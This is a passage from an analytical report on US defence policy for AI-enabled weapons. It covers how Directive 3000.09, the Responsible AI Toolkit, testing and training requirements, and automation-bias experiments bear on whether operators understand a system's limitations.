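The most direct provision requires the armed services and defence agencies to set up training, doctrine and procedures, and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how a weapon's autonomy functions and what it can and cannot do. This understanding must cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to the system.

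The directive goes a little further than the Political Declaration's "capabilities and limitations". Because it includes "functioning", an operator who had memorised two error rates from a test range would probably fall short. She would also need to know, for example, that the drone uses a daylight camera and responds to shape. Because the directive mentions enemy action, her training should cover tarpaulins and painted roofs as well as snow. The "traceable" principle leaves open who is responsible for the training, but the directive assigns it to the service or agency that owns the weapon.

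The same organisations must certify that they have trained the operators. The directive doesn't require a certificate for commanders, although the commander decides where the drone flies and may never have spent a whole shift watching its screen.

A separate provision sets requirements for the screen and controls so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. Trained operators must find them readily understandable. The directive gives the example of an interface that shows which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. An operator of the armed drone should therefore be able to tell whether pressing a button only confirms a target or also releases the weapon. The screen must also give clear feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

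The rule less clearly requires the screen to warn her about snow. The directive's glossary describes an "operating state" as a variable that reflects the system's status, which suggests modes such as searching, tracking and firing. On that narrow reading, a screen could meet the rule while showing a box around a snow-covered tractor with no warning that the box may be wrong. On a broader reading, the status would include whether the image is unlike the training images. The provision's purpose supports the broader reading, since nobody can make an informed decision about a box without knowing that it is nearly worthless. But the text doesn't mention error rates, confidence scores or operating conditions in connection with the screen.

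The words "trained operators" also allow designers to rely on training instead of making the screen clearer. If operators in a trial find the screen confusing, the contractor can redesign it or propose another day of training, which is often cheaper.

For specialists, the Department of Defense requires the technology and data behind a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The word "explainable" doesn't appear in the "traceable" principle. As worded, the provision requires personnel to be able to explain the technologies and data sources. It doesn't require the weapon to explain its outputs, so operators aren't entitled to a reason for each box. An engineer could satisfy the provision by describing what kind of model the drone uses and which images it learned from, without knowing why it marked a particular lorry.

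The directive ties this requirement to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the system. More transparency is therefore appropriate for a drone that fires missiles than for one that jams radios. Like the principle, the directive does not define "relevant personnel".

### What senior officials verify

A drone that fired at whatever it marked as a target would normally need approval twice, once before formal development, which begins after the early design work is finished, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

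The first review covers the design and plans for testing, since there is no finished weapon to train anyone on. Most of the requirements about understanding come in the second review. There, the three officials must verify that adequate training and procedures are available and that operators and commanders use them to understand the system. They must also verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface, and that the interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment.

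The demonstration is the most demanding part. A model card cannot show how operators will behave, so somebody has to watch them use the system. A fair demonstration for the drone would include snow and a road full of civilian traffic. However, the directive sets no pass mark, and the organisation that wants the weapon will probably choose the conditions. The check on training is also weaker than it appears, because operators can use a course without coming to understand the weapon. The operators who take part in the demonstration will have left their posts after a few years, and their successors depend on the service's duty to keep reviewing its training. The three senior officials don't supervise those reviews.

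The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't extend to the rules on interfaces and training, so the army would still have to train its operators, but no senior official outside the army would verify that it had.

Outsiders can learn very little about how reviewers judge understanding. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created in 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official said he could not comment on individual weapons.

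An approved weapon needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Moving the drone from a desert to a snowy plain might require one. Retraining its model so that it marks slightly more vehicles of both kinds probably wouldn't, but the army would still have to test the new version, partly to make sure that no critical safety feature had got worse.

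Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This is a sensible precaution against faults that appear in the field, but operators' knowledge can go out of date sooner when developers can replace the model quickly, and the directive sets no deadline for telling operators what has changed.

Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in each region, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and operator training. Flying a drone in January could break that rule if it was tested only in summer, so the commander's staff have to know which seasons the tests covered.

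In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop", which makes the directive sound stricter than it is. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it defines and permits weapons that engage targets without further operator input. The same official says the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. If that is right, the operator and commander have more reason to ask for the winter results.

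### The update due in September 2026

These provisions may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The department may be late, or may have issued an update without publishing it.

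The order gives little guidance on understanding. The update has to be consistent with the administration's policy that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a list that doesn't include "traceable" or "explainable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This requires some functional understanding, because an officer cannot correct an error she doesn't recognise. A revision could therefore keep the rules on training, drop the word "explainable", and still comply with the order.

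Commentators have concentrated on the definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them without starting again. The definitions affect how much understanding is required because they determine whether the rules on screens and training apply to a given drone.

### From the Pathway to the Toolkit

AI in weapons must also be consistent with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the department's plan of work issued in 2022. The Pathway starts from six priorities in the Deputy Secretary's 2021 memorandum, including warfighter trust, checking requirements and a trained AI workforce. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Pathway divides these priorities into 64 "lines of effort" and assigns each to particular offices. This work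 is intended to produce tools, processes and resources for applying the AI principles at every stage of a system's life.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, supplies guidance and policy. The services and agencies carry out most of the work and must staff it. One of the first lines of effort they completed was to appoint or hire people to lead on Responsible AI. The drone's programme manager can therefore consult a Responsible AI lead, but appointing one doesn't establish what an operator should know before a winter flight.

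The weapons directive instructs CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the AI principles into practice. For the "traceable" principle, such a requirement might be that nine out of ten operators can identify the conditions in which the boxes are unreliable. But the material CDAO has published for project teams is mostly questions, without pass marks.

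GAO reports that under the department's January 2026 strategy, "Responsible AI" also includes using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. This added meaning concerns what the department may do with a model rather than what anyone knows about it.

Some of the questions come from guidelines and worksheets that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, wrote in 2021. Its project managers and contractors were meant to go through them together during planning, development and deployment. CDAO built on them for its Responsible AI Toolkit, according to its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. CDAO announced the Toolkit in November 2023 in *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) and described it at the time as a voluntary process.

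A project team using the Toolkit works through six activities whose initials spell SHIELD: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. The main product is a list of Statements of Concern, each a sentence or two about a risk or an opportunity, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. The team then ranks the statements and proposes responses. One statement for the drone might read, "Few training images show snow, so the model may mislabel vehicles in winter." The team might rate this as likely and severe, and propose winter tests and a second person to check each box.

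The Toolkit also has a table of roles, which assigns each question to the person best placed to answer it. A data engineer answers the question about the images and a tester the one about error rates, so the programme manager doesn't have to chase experts or answer questions outside their own knowledge. This is a good way to get accurate answers, but it may leave no one who knows both that the images were taken in summer and that the unit leaves in January, unless somebody reads all the answers together.

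The table below sets out the main tools. It lists likely readers because none of these documents specifies who must read it.

| Tool | What goes in | Who fills it in | What comes out | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway (2022) | Six department-wide priorities | CDAO, the services and agencies | Guidance, tools and assigned roles | Officials and project teams |
| Defense Innovation Unit worksheets (2021) | Answers about a project's plans, development and deployment | Project managers and contractors | Completed worksheets | The same people |
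| Toolkit assessment (2023) | Answers about risks, performance, users and monitoring | Several roles, according to the question | Statements of Concern and plans to deal with them | The project team and senior leaders |
| Data card | Facts about the training data | Different roles for different fields | A record of the dataset | Developers, testers and auditors |
| Model card | Purpose, training data, measured performance and known limits | Mostly the developers | A short summary of the model | Testers, reviewers and the programme office |
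| Test report | Results under stated conditions | Testers | Evidence for or against fielding | The programme office and approvers |

CDAO bases its templates for the two cards on a 2022 study by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The cards are meant to provide a traceable record of data sources, a model's limits, risks and the steps taken against those risks, according to CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a set of slides from a Defense Department information centre.

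### What testers have to find out

The weapons directive requires developmental tests, which show whether a weapon meets its technical requirements, and operational tests, which show whether it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department's director of operational testing approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes and others that office oversees. For AI, testers must confirm that the model is robust and look for unanticipated behaviour.

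The Toolkit's questions are closer to what an operator needs. CDAO wants teams to explain how they will measure error rates and failure modes, and how they have checked that these stay the same in unusual cases and real settings. A team that answered fully for the drone would have to break its results down by season and would find the winter failure.

Not every team has someone who can answer fully. CDAO (2022) described expertise in ethics, AI and testing as scarce, and planned tools that would let ordinary staff draft evaluation plans for specialists to correct. According to GAO, the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, so some such arrangement is hard to avoid. It works well if the template prompts a beginner to ask about seasons. If it doesn't, the specialist has to notice the omission in a plan that otherwise looks complete, which is harder than correcting a mistake.

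Users could help if they are consulted early. A driver from a northern base knows what the roads look like in January. If someone asks her in the first month of the project, the contractor can collect winter images before training the model, instead of having to retrain it after delivery. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news report on another GAO study, says the department's test policies did not fully follow practices such as bringing in testers early and repeatedly collecting users' feedback. In that study GAO called the role of the test organisations "reactive". Its findings concern weapons in general, but acting on late feedback probably costs more for a learned model, because its faults often lie in data collected at the start.

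In the June memorandum, the White House ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. White House officials are to review the methods before any publication, and parts may be classified. A classified method can still produce useful warnings for operators if someone writes them at a classification level the operators are cleared to read.

### From the requirement to the operator's screen

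Suppose a brigade asks for an unarmed drone that recognises military vehicles in all seasons, and the contractor trains the model on summer images. In testing, the model scores the same as in the earlier example, 93 per cent overall but only 50 per cent on the 100 winter images. The table uses invented entries to show how that finding would appear in the documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Entry | What the next reader can't tell from it |
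|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Brigade staff | "Recognises military vehicles in all seasons" | How often it may be wrong |
| Contract | Acquisition staff | 90 per cent accuracy on the test images | Whether it must reach 90 per cent in each season |
| Data card | Data engineers | 40,000 images, taken from April to October | That the model may fail in snow |
| Model card | Model developers | 93 per cent accuracy, weaker in snow | How much weaker |
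| Test report | Testers | 98 per cent in summer, 50 per cent in winter | What the unit should do about it |
| Approval summary | Programme office | 93 per cent, above the required 90 | That winter differs from summer |
| Operators' lesson | Unit trainers | "Take care in bad weather" | That boxes in snow are no better than a coin toss |
| Screen | Interface designers | A box with a score of 97 | That the weather matters at all |

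Every entry is true, and nobody has hidden anything. The winter result disappears because each author writes a shorter document for a busier reader. Some shortening is necessary because a commander can't study every test report, but the programme office cut the one result that should have changed her decision.

The first loss occurs in the contract. Acquisition staff translate what the unit needs into performance specifications, as CDAO describes the process, and "in all seasons" becomes a single percentage. The contract also determines what the department can inspect later. If it doesn't secure access to the training images, auditors can't discover that they all show summer. Officials working on Maven, which finds and identifies objects in images and video for military commands, struggled to work out what data and intellectual property rights they would need, according to Biometric Update's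 *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. They were concerned about future competition between suppliers, but an auditor would need some of the same rights.

The data card includes the crucial fact, but only some readers can use it. "April to October" will alarm somebody who has served in Norway, but an engineer in Arizona may not see why it matters.

Even the test report has limits that a summary will probably leave out. If the model gets 50 of 100 winter images right, its true accuracy in winter is likely to be between about 40 and 60 per cent, which is precise enough to show that it does badly. But if only ten of those images show snow at dusk and the model gets five of them right, its true accuracy in those conditions could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent, which tells the testers almost nothing. If the report gives both results as "50 per cent", readers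 will think they are equally well established.

The score on the screen looks like a measure of whether the box is right. The model produces a score, such as 97, and developers can check how often boxes with similar scores are right. Suppose that 96 of 100 high-scoring boxes are right in summer but only 52 of 100 in winter. The operator would see the same score in both seasons. A designer would have to read the test report, not just the approval summary, to see a reason to remove the score in snow or replace it with a warning.

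If the model draws a box around 95 per cent of military vehicles, it misses ten out of every 200, and nothing on the screen shows that it missed them. A screen full of boxes encourages an operator to look only at the boxes, but if she knows the detection rate from the model card, she has reason to keep watching the unmarked traffic.

Developers also need to learn from operators. An operator may notice that the model keeps marking snow-covered haystacks. If the operator merely learns to ignore them, the contractor will train the next version on the same data. In the Toolkit, CDAO asks whether users can flag such problems, whether the team logs failures and how it will find their causes. In an October 2026 GAO survey of ten AI projects, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI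 Use Cases*, 2026). The projects included target recognition (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

### Whether the documents reach the people who use the system

A programme could complete all of this paperwork without its operators understanding the system any better. Much of the material seems intended for reviewers. In the CSIAC slides, data and model cards support traceability, and dashboards show executives whether projects comply and where the risks are. The slides also list user research tools, which can improve a screen, but they include nothing that is obviously equivalent to a one-page warning for the person watching it.

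The order of steps in the Toolkit's deployment stage could make this worse. The team runs operational tests, trains the users, sets up incident procedures and dashboards for senior leaders, and only then updates the data and model cards. If the operational tests reveal the problem with snow, the finding may enter the model card after the operators have finished training. A careful team would correct the training at once, which the Toolkit allows, but a team that only followed the list might not.

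One odd question in CDAO's Toolkit is whether the team has addressed biases, including automation bias among users, or "leveraged" them in ways that help the system succeed. Some uses of bias may be harmless, such as putting the most urgent message at the top because people read that first. But a designer could also colour the boxes red because operators accept red boxes faster, and count that as leveraging bias. The Declaration treats automation bias as a danger that understanding should reduce, and a target-recognition project shouldn't have the option of exploiting it.

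Even so, the tools do cover users. CDAO expects end users, among others, to take part in the assessment. At deployment, it asks how the team makes sure that users understand the system's functions, limitations and errors, and it tells the team to evaluate whether the training succeeded. These are the right things to check, and evaluating the training goes further than recording attendance.

Operators also don't need to read most of the documents, but they do need someone to turn them into instructions. A pilot, for example, doesn't read the wind-tunnel report, because the flight manual gives her the speed limits that engineers derived from it.

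The strength of that obligation depends on the kind of system. For an armed drone, the directive requires the service to make operators and commanders understand its limitations. The unarmed drone is covered instead by the general "traceable" principle and a voluntary questionnaire. Maven also appears to fall outside the directive when it only locates objects for analysts, because the directive applies only to weapons. The objection is therefore strongest for decision-support software, where a person's judgment is often the main protection against the model's errors.

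Even for weapons, nothing in the directive links the model card to the operators' course. The army could have an accurate card and an approved course that omits the card's main limitation. It would help if the developers and the unit recorded on the card, beside each known limitation, where the operator will encounter it and who is responsible for putting it there. For snow, they might list a warning on the screen, a question in the operators' test and a standing order for a second check. An auditor could tell within minutes from a blank entry that a warning had not reached the unit. The list would have to be short, because an operator who gets 30 warnings will soon ignore them all. The testers and the unit would therefore need to agree on the few that should change what she does.

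## Training, and whether it produces the required understanding

A model card's warning about snow helps only if the drone's operator has learned what to do about it. The US armed forces are training very large numbers of people in AI, but the courses they have publicised mostly teach AI in general. Measure G of the Political Declaration calls for people to understand the particular systems they use or approve. The experimental evidence gives some reason to doubt that general courses produce this understanding.

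### Training by role

Congress required the DoD to write an AI education strategy, which came out in 2020. Its primary objective is "to accelerate the delivery of AI capabilities at scale", according to the Naval War College Foundation's *DoD Releases AI Education Strategy* (2020). Education was therefore mainly a way to get more AI into use, although the strategy covers technical and non-technical jobs at every grade.

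In the strategy, the Department of Defense (2020) sorts its workforce into six groups by what they do with AI, from "Lead AI" for senior leaders to "Employ AI" for end users. The drone's operator is an end user. According to JAIC's *Education & Training* page, the aim is for end users to be "fluent in the aspects of AI that are increasingly relevant for their work".

Dividing people by role makes sense, but people in the same role may use very different systems. An operator who monitors a system that detects objects on a road and a clerk who asks a language model for summaries are both end users. A lesson on how snow affects detection is useless to the clerk.

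Training by role also requires the department to know who has which role. In December 2023 GAO reported that the DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Officials had written descriptions of AI work roles and listed some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But nobody was responsible for entering the roles in the personnel systems or setting up a qualification programme, and neither task had a timetable. The department's plans also used different names for overlapping groups, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

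The DoD partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024 the department planned to code the roles by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update, and all three recommendations were still open. Two of them concern CDAO, since renamed SIO. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the renamed office to tell the public as much as CDAO did.

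CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* proposes that the department start counting its AI workforce by reusing a two-digit function code to record each post's AI group. Every post in the department already has this code, which is outdated and little used.

The missing count probably matters more for specialists than for the drone's operators. The department can't plan how many testers and auditors to train if it doesn't know how many it has. A unit can find out who uses its drone from the duty roster, and measure G doesn't require much more record-keeping than that.

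### General courses and particular systems

The Marine Corps has one of the broadest training requirements. Its *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active and reserve Marine to take a 45-minute online course once, by 31 December 2026. The course introduces AI concepts and uses, and emphasises "awareness rather than technical expertise". Experts discuss policy and operations in interview-style segments, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026).

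The desired result is that Marines "possess an intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI tools in a "risk-informed" way, and so work faster. That is a reasonable goal for an introduction, but it concerns willingness to use AI, whereas measure G concerns judging when to rely on it. The order requires units to track who has completed the course but doesn't mention a test. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year.

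Access to AI is growing at the same time. The Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The wider licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), so a Marine could have a Maven account almost three months before the deadline for the basic course. The account may well come with separate lessons on Maven, and those lessons, rather than the basic course, would have to cover how often Maven misidentifies vehicles.

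Other courses are closer to daily work but still teach habits for a whole class of tools. DVIDS's *AI education enhances workforce productivity* describes an Army course, "AI 201", that teaches soldiers to ask which parts of a task AI can handle and which parts people should do. *Tailoring generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the Air Force has worked on generative AI training for particular roles. It would also be useful for the drone's operator to ask which parts of her task to hand over, but she can't answer that without knowing that the boxes fail in snow.

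General AI literacy has some value for the operator. If she has learned that models often do badly on images unlike their training data, she might ask whether the tests covered winter, but she would still need someone to tell her the answer.

In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, by 3 October. The curriculum is meant to train "relevant personnel", a term the memorandum again leaves undefined, to use AI systems in line with official guidance. It is also meant to keep them literate in "the current AI frontier, including its capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security".

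The last phrase resembles measure G, but it refers to the limitations of frontier AI, not those of the particular system a person uses. An officer could learn that the newest language models sometimes invent facts without learning anything about a drone model from 2024. The instruction to train people to use AI systems in line with guidance allows for lessons on particular systems, if the guidance for those systems states their limits.

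By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the curriculum existed. On 7 December, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that the department was still creating some "very basic" but required AI training, citing the head of its counterintelligence and security academy. That training may or may not be part of the curriculum. A year earlier, the department had put its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*).

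### Does knowing about AI help people catch its mistakes?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people with different amounts of AI knowledge respond to advice from an AI. The participants were 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail.

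After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer after participants gave their own, which they could then keep or change. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

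Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers attribute this pattern to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it.

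If that is right, a short general course could make some people rely on AI more. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because it measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything. The fall among the most knowledgeable also rests on only 25 of the 9,016 people, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake either, because the AI was sometimes right. When people who had done badly during practice changed their answer on an AI's advice, the change was right about half the time if they knew little about AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time if they knew a lot. So AI knowledge may help people choose which advice to take, as well as affecting how often they take it.

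Results from the general public apply only partly to the drone's operator. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. A trained operator should be able to recognise most vehicles herself.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. The table gives the main results. Its two rows on right and wrong advice cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer.

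| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The percentages in that row are shares of all trials, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

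Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training, which includes lessons on AI, probably helped, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, took part three years after the public did, and were much better at the task. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups, because people's AI background didn't predict how often they followed wrong advice.

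The figures for rejecting right advice look too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which comes to about 520 trials with advice, and the table lists 516. Since the researchers randomised the advice, it should have agreed with the cadet in about half of those. So the 44 per cent probably includes many cadets who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

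Operators may also reject good advice, and a lesson that shows only failures could make this more likely. An operator who has seen 50 slides of tractors mislabelled as tanks may start to dismiss boxes around real tanks. Measure G mentions only automation bias, but "appropriate context-informed judgments" should include accepting a box when it is correct.

### Confidence, explanations and what the experiments leave out

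The descriptions of testing are the closest thing to a confidence score in these experiments. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets matched their trust to the evidence.

The result shows that the cadets listened to the description, but not that listening helped them, because the advisers described as "extensively tested" were no more accurate than the others. The drone's operator could be in the same position in January if she hears that the contractor tested the model thoroughly but not that the tests took place in summer.

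Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 98 per cent of the boxes be correct all summer may be especially slow to notice the first wrong ones in November.

They also cite a 2025 review of automation bias in work with AI, which found that the best designs get people to engage critically with an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A caption such as "large angular vehicle" under a box might therefore make the operator more confident without giving her a way to check it. A close-up of the vehicle would probably be more useful, because she could look at it herself.

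Neither aircraft experiment is a direct test of measure G, because the AI's errors followed no pattern and participants could not learn to predict when it would fail. A better test, using the drone, would be to teach one group of operators about the model's weakness in snow, give another group a general AI course of the same length, and compare them on images that neither group had seen. If the group that took the general course did as well, the case for teaching each system separately would be much weaker.

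### Patriot and Aegis

Military experience with older automation suggests that people can trust it too much or too little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

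Patriot did not rely on a learned model, but its crews needed the same kind of functional understanding as the drone's operator. They had to know that the system could misidentify a friendly aircraft as a missile, and what was likely to be in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew constantly during the invasion and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so almost any aircraft they detected was friendly. Even a small error rate could therefore produce mostly false alarms, as on the quiet road where most boxes are wrong.

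The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Its crews can set rules for what it may engage automatically and what needs a person's decision, and they can change those rules as the threat changes. People often contrast this with the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic settings in 2003. The contrast supports letting commanders choose how much to automate, but only if they know enough about the system to choose well.

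An Aegis crew has also made a fatal mistake by distrusting its system. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Keeping people in charge therefore doesn't prevent errors if they can't tell when the system is right.

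These few accidents involved systems with different jobs, so they can't show which service trained its people better. Patriot crews facing a ballistic missile have less time than a ship's crew watching an airliner, which gives the Army a better reason to automate. But a setting that suits missiles can be dangerous around friendly aircraft, and crews need to know when to change it.

### What a pass mark would look like

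A quiz can show that an operator remembers the drone's error rates. An exercise using boxes the model drew on images of summer roads, snowy fields and highways would show whether she can predict its mistakes, but only if the images are new to her. Otherwise she could pass by remembering which images the model got wrong.

The procedure in the aircraft experiments would work well if it were changed to show the operator the real model's boxes, including its mistakes. She would classify a vehicle, see the model's box and give a final answer. The trainer could then see whether the model improved her answers or made them worse.

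The result needs two numbers. Suppose the test contains 100 boxes, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

| Operator | Right boxes accepted | Wrong boxes rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Knows the model's failures | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 86 |

The unit could require the operator to accept at least 85 per cent of the right boxes and reject at least 75 per cent of the wrong ones. Both thresholds matter because a pass mark of 60 correct decisions would let through someone who never questions a box, and a pass mark based only on wrong boxes would let through someone who ignores the model altogether. The exact figures should depend on what happens after a mistake, and they should be higher if artillery may fire on her report.

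The test also has to be long enough that an operator is unlikely to pass by guessing. Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten boxes has about a one in six chance of getting at least seven right. With 40 boxes and the same 70 per cent pass mark, the chance falls to about one in 100. The operator should take a new test after any major update to the model.

The department is already moving towards testing performance in another field, cybersecurity. All its cybersecurity roles will now include AI as "a fundamental requirement in training", and it plans to judge applicants on a cyber range, a simulated network (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). Mark Gorak, the official in charge, wants to test every task a job requires, under a strict time limit, and encourages applicants to use AI.

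An applicant who accepts a wrong answer from the AI might fail, so such a test could partly measure reliance. But Gorak asks only whether people can do the job. To test whether they can also predict a particular model's mistakes, examiners would have to include tasks they knew the AI would get wrong. Armed forces may run tests like this without publishing them, and they have good reason to keep the tasks secret, because an enemy could use them to find the model's weaknesses.

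### When there is no time to think

Someone who passes a test in calm conditions may still do badly when tired and facing a long queue. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

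The pace of recent operations makes the concern plausible. A defence official quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence communications and intelligence, said there were 13,000 tactical fire missions in 38 days during the US campaign against Iran. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams presumably worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone had to make a decision.

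Staff numbers may matter as much as speed. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the targeting performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Much of the work Maven replaced was probably routine, but fewer people are left to notice an error.

The experiments provide little evidence about time pressure by itself. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often. But those rounds were harder because of hidden features as well as time limits, and it is reasonable to rely on advice when an aircraft is hard to see.

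An operator with two seconds for each box can't recall a lesson and apply it, so training may not hold up under such pressure. The unit can, however, do some of the thinking beforehand and build it into procedures and screens. For example, the screen could hide the model's label until the operator has entered her own. That makes it harder for her to accept a box without looking, although it adds a few seconds each time. But Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing orders require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even when no individual is biased.

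A good procedure has the operator spend more time where the model is weak. Suppose she gets 300 boxes an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each, and a careful check takes a minute. If 30 of the boxes come from a snowy stretch of road, she can check those carefully in half an hour and still have almost seven seconds for each of the others. If the screen sorts the boxes for her, she doesn't have to remember the lesson about snow, but whoever wrote the sorting rule must have known about it.

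If snow covers the whole area, carefully checking 300 boxes would take five hours of work for every hour of flight. No amount of training would let one operator keep up. The commander would have to assign four more people, fly over less ground or stop using the boxes.

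## Whether the US requirements bind, and whether they are followed

A commander who makes one operator check 300 boxes an hour on snowy images may be acting against the Defense Department's AI principles, but those principles are internal policy. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them by memorandum in February 2020, and any later secretary can amend or withdraw them the same way. A civilian whose lorry the drone mislabelled would be very unlikely to win a lawsuit by arguing that the operator lacked "an appropriate understanding" of the technology.

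Policy does have force inside the department. Superiors can order the commander to follow it and discipline her if she refuses. A programme office can also write parts of it into a contract. If the drone's contract requires the contractor to hand over the training images, the government can enforce that clause even if the principle behind it is later withdrawn.

The table sets the principle beside the other main American rules. Only section 1533, part of the annual defence law, is a statute.

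| Rule | Who can change it | What it requires that bears on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| "Traceable" principle (2020) | Secretary of Defense | "Appropriate understanding" and auditable records |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The department, which must inform Congress | Training, readable screens, and technology that personnel can audit and explain |
| Section 1533 (2025) | Congress | Records of how developers built a model, and tests |
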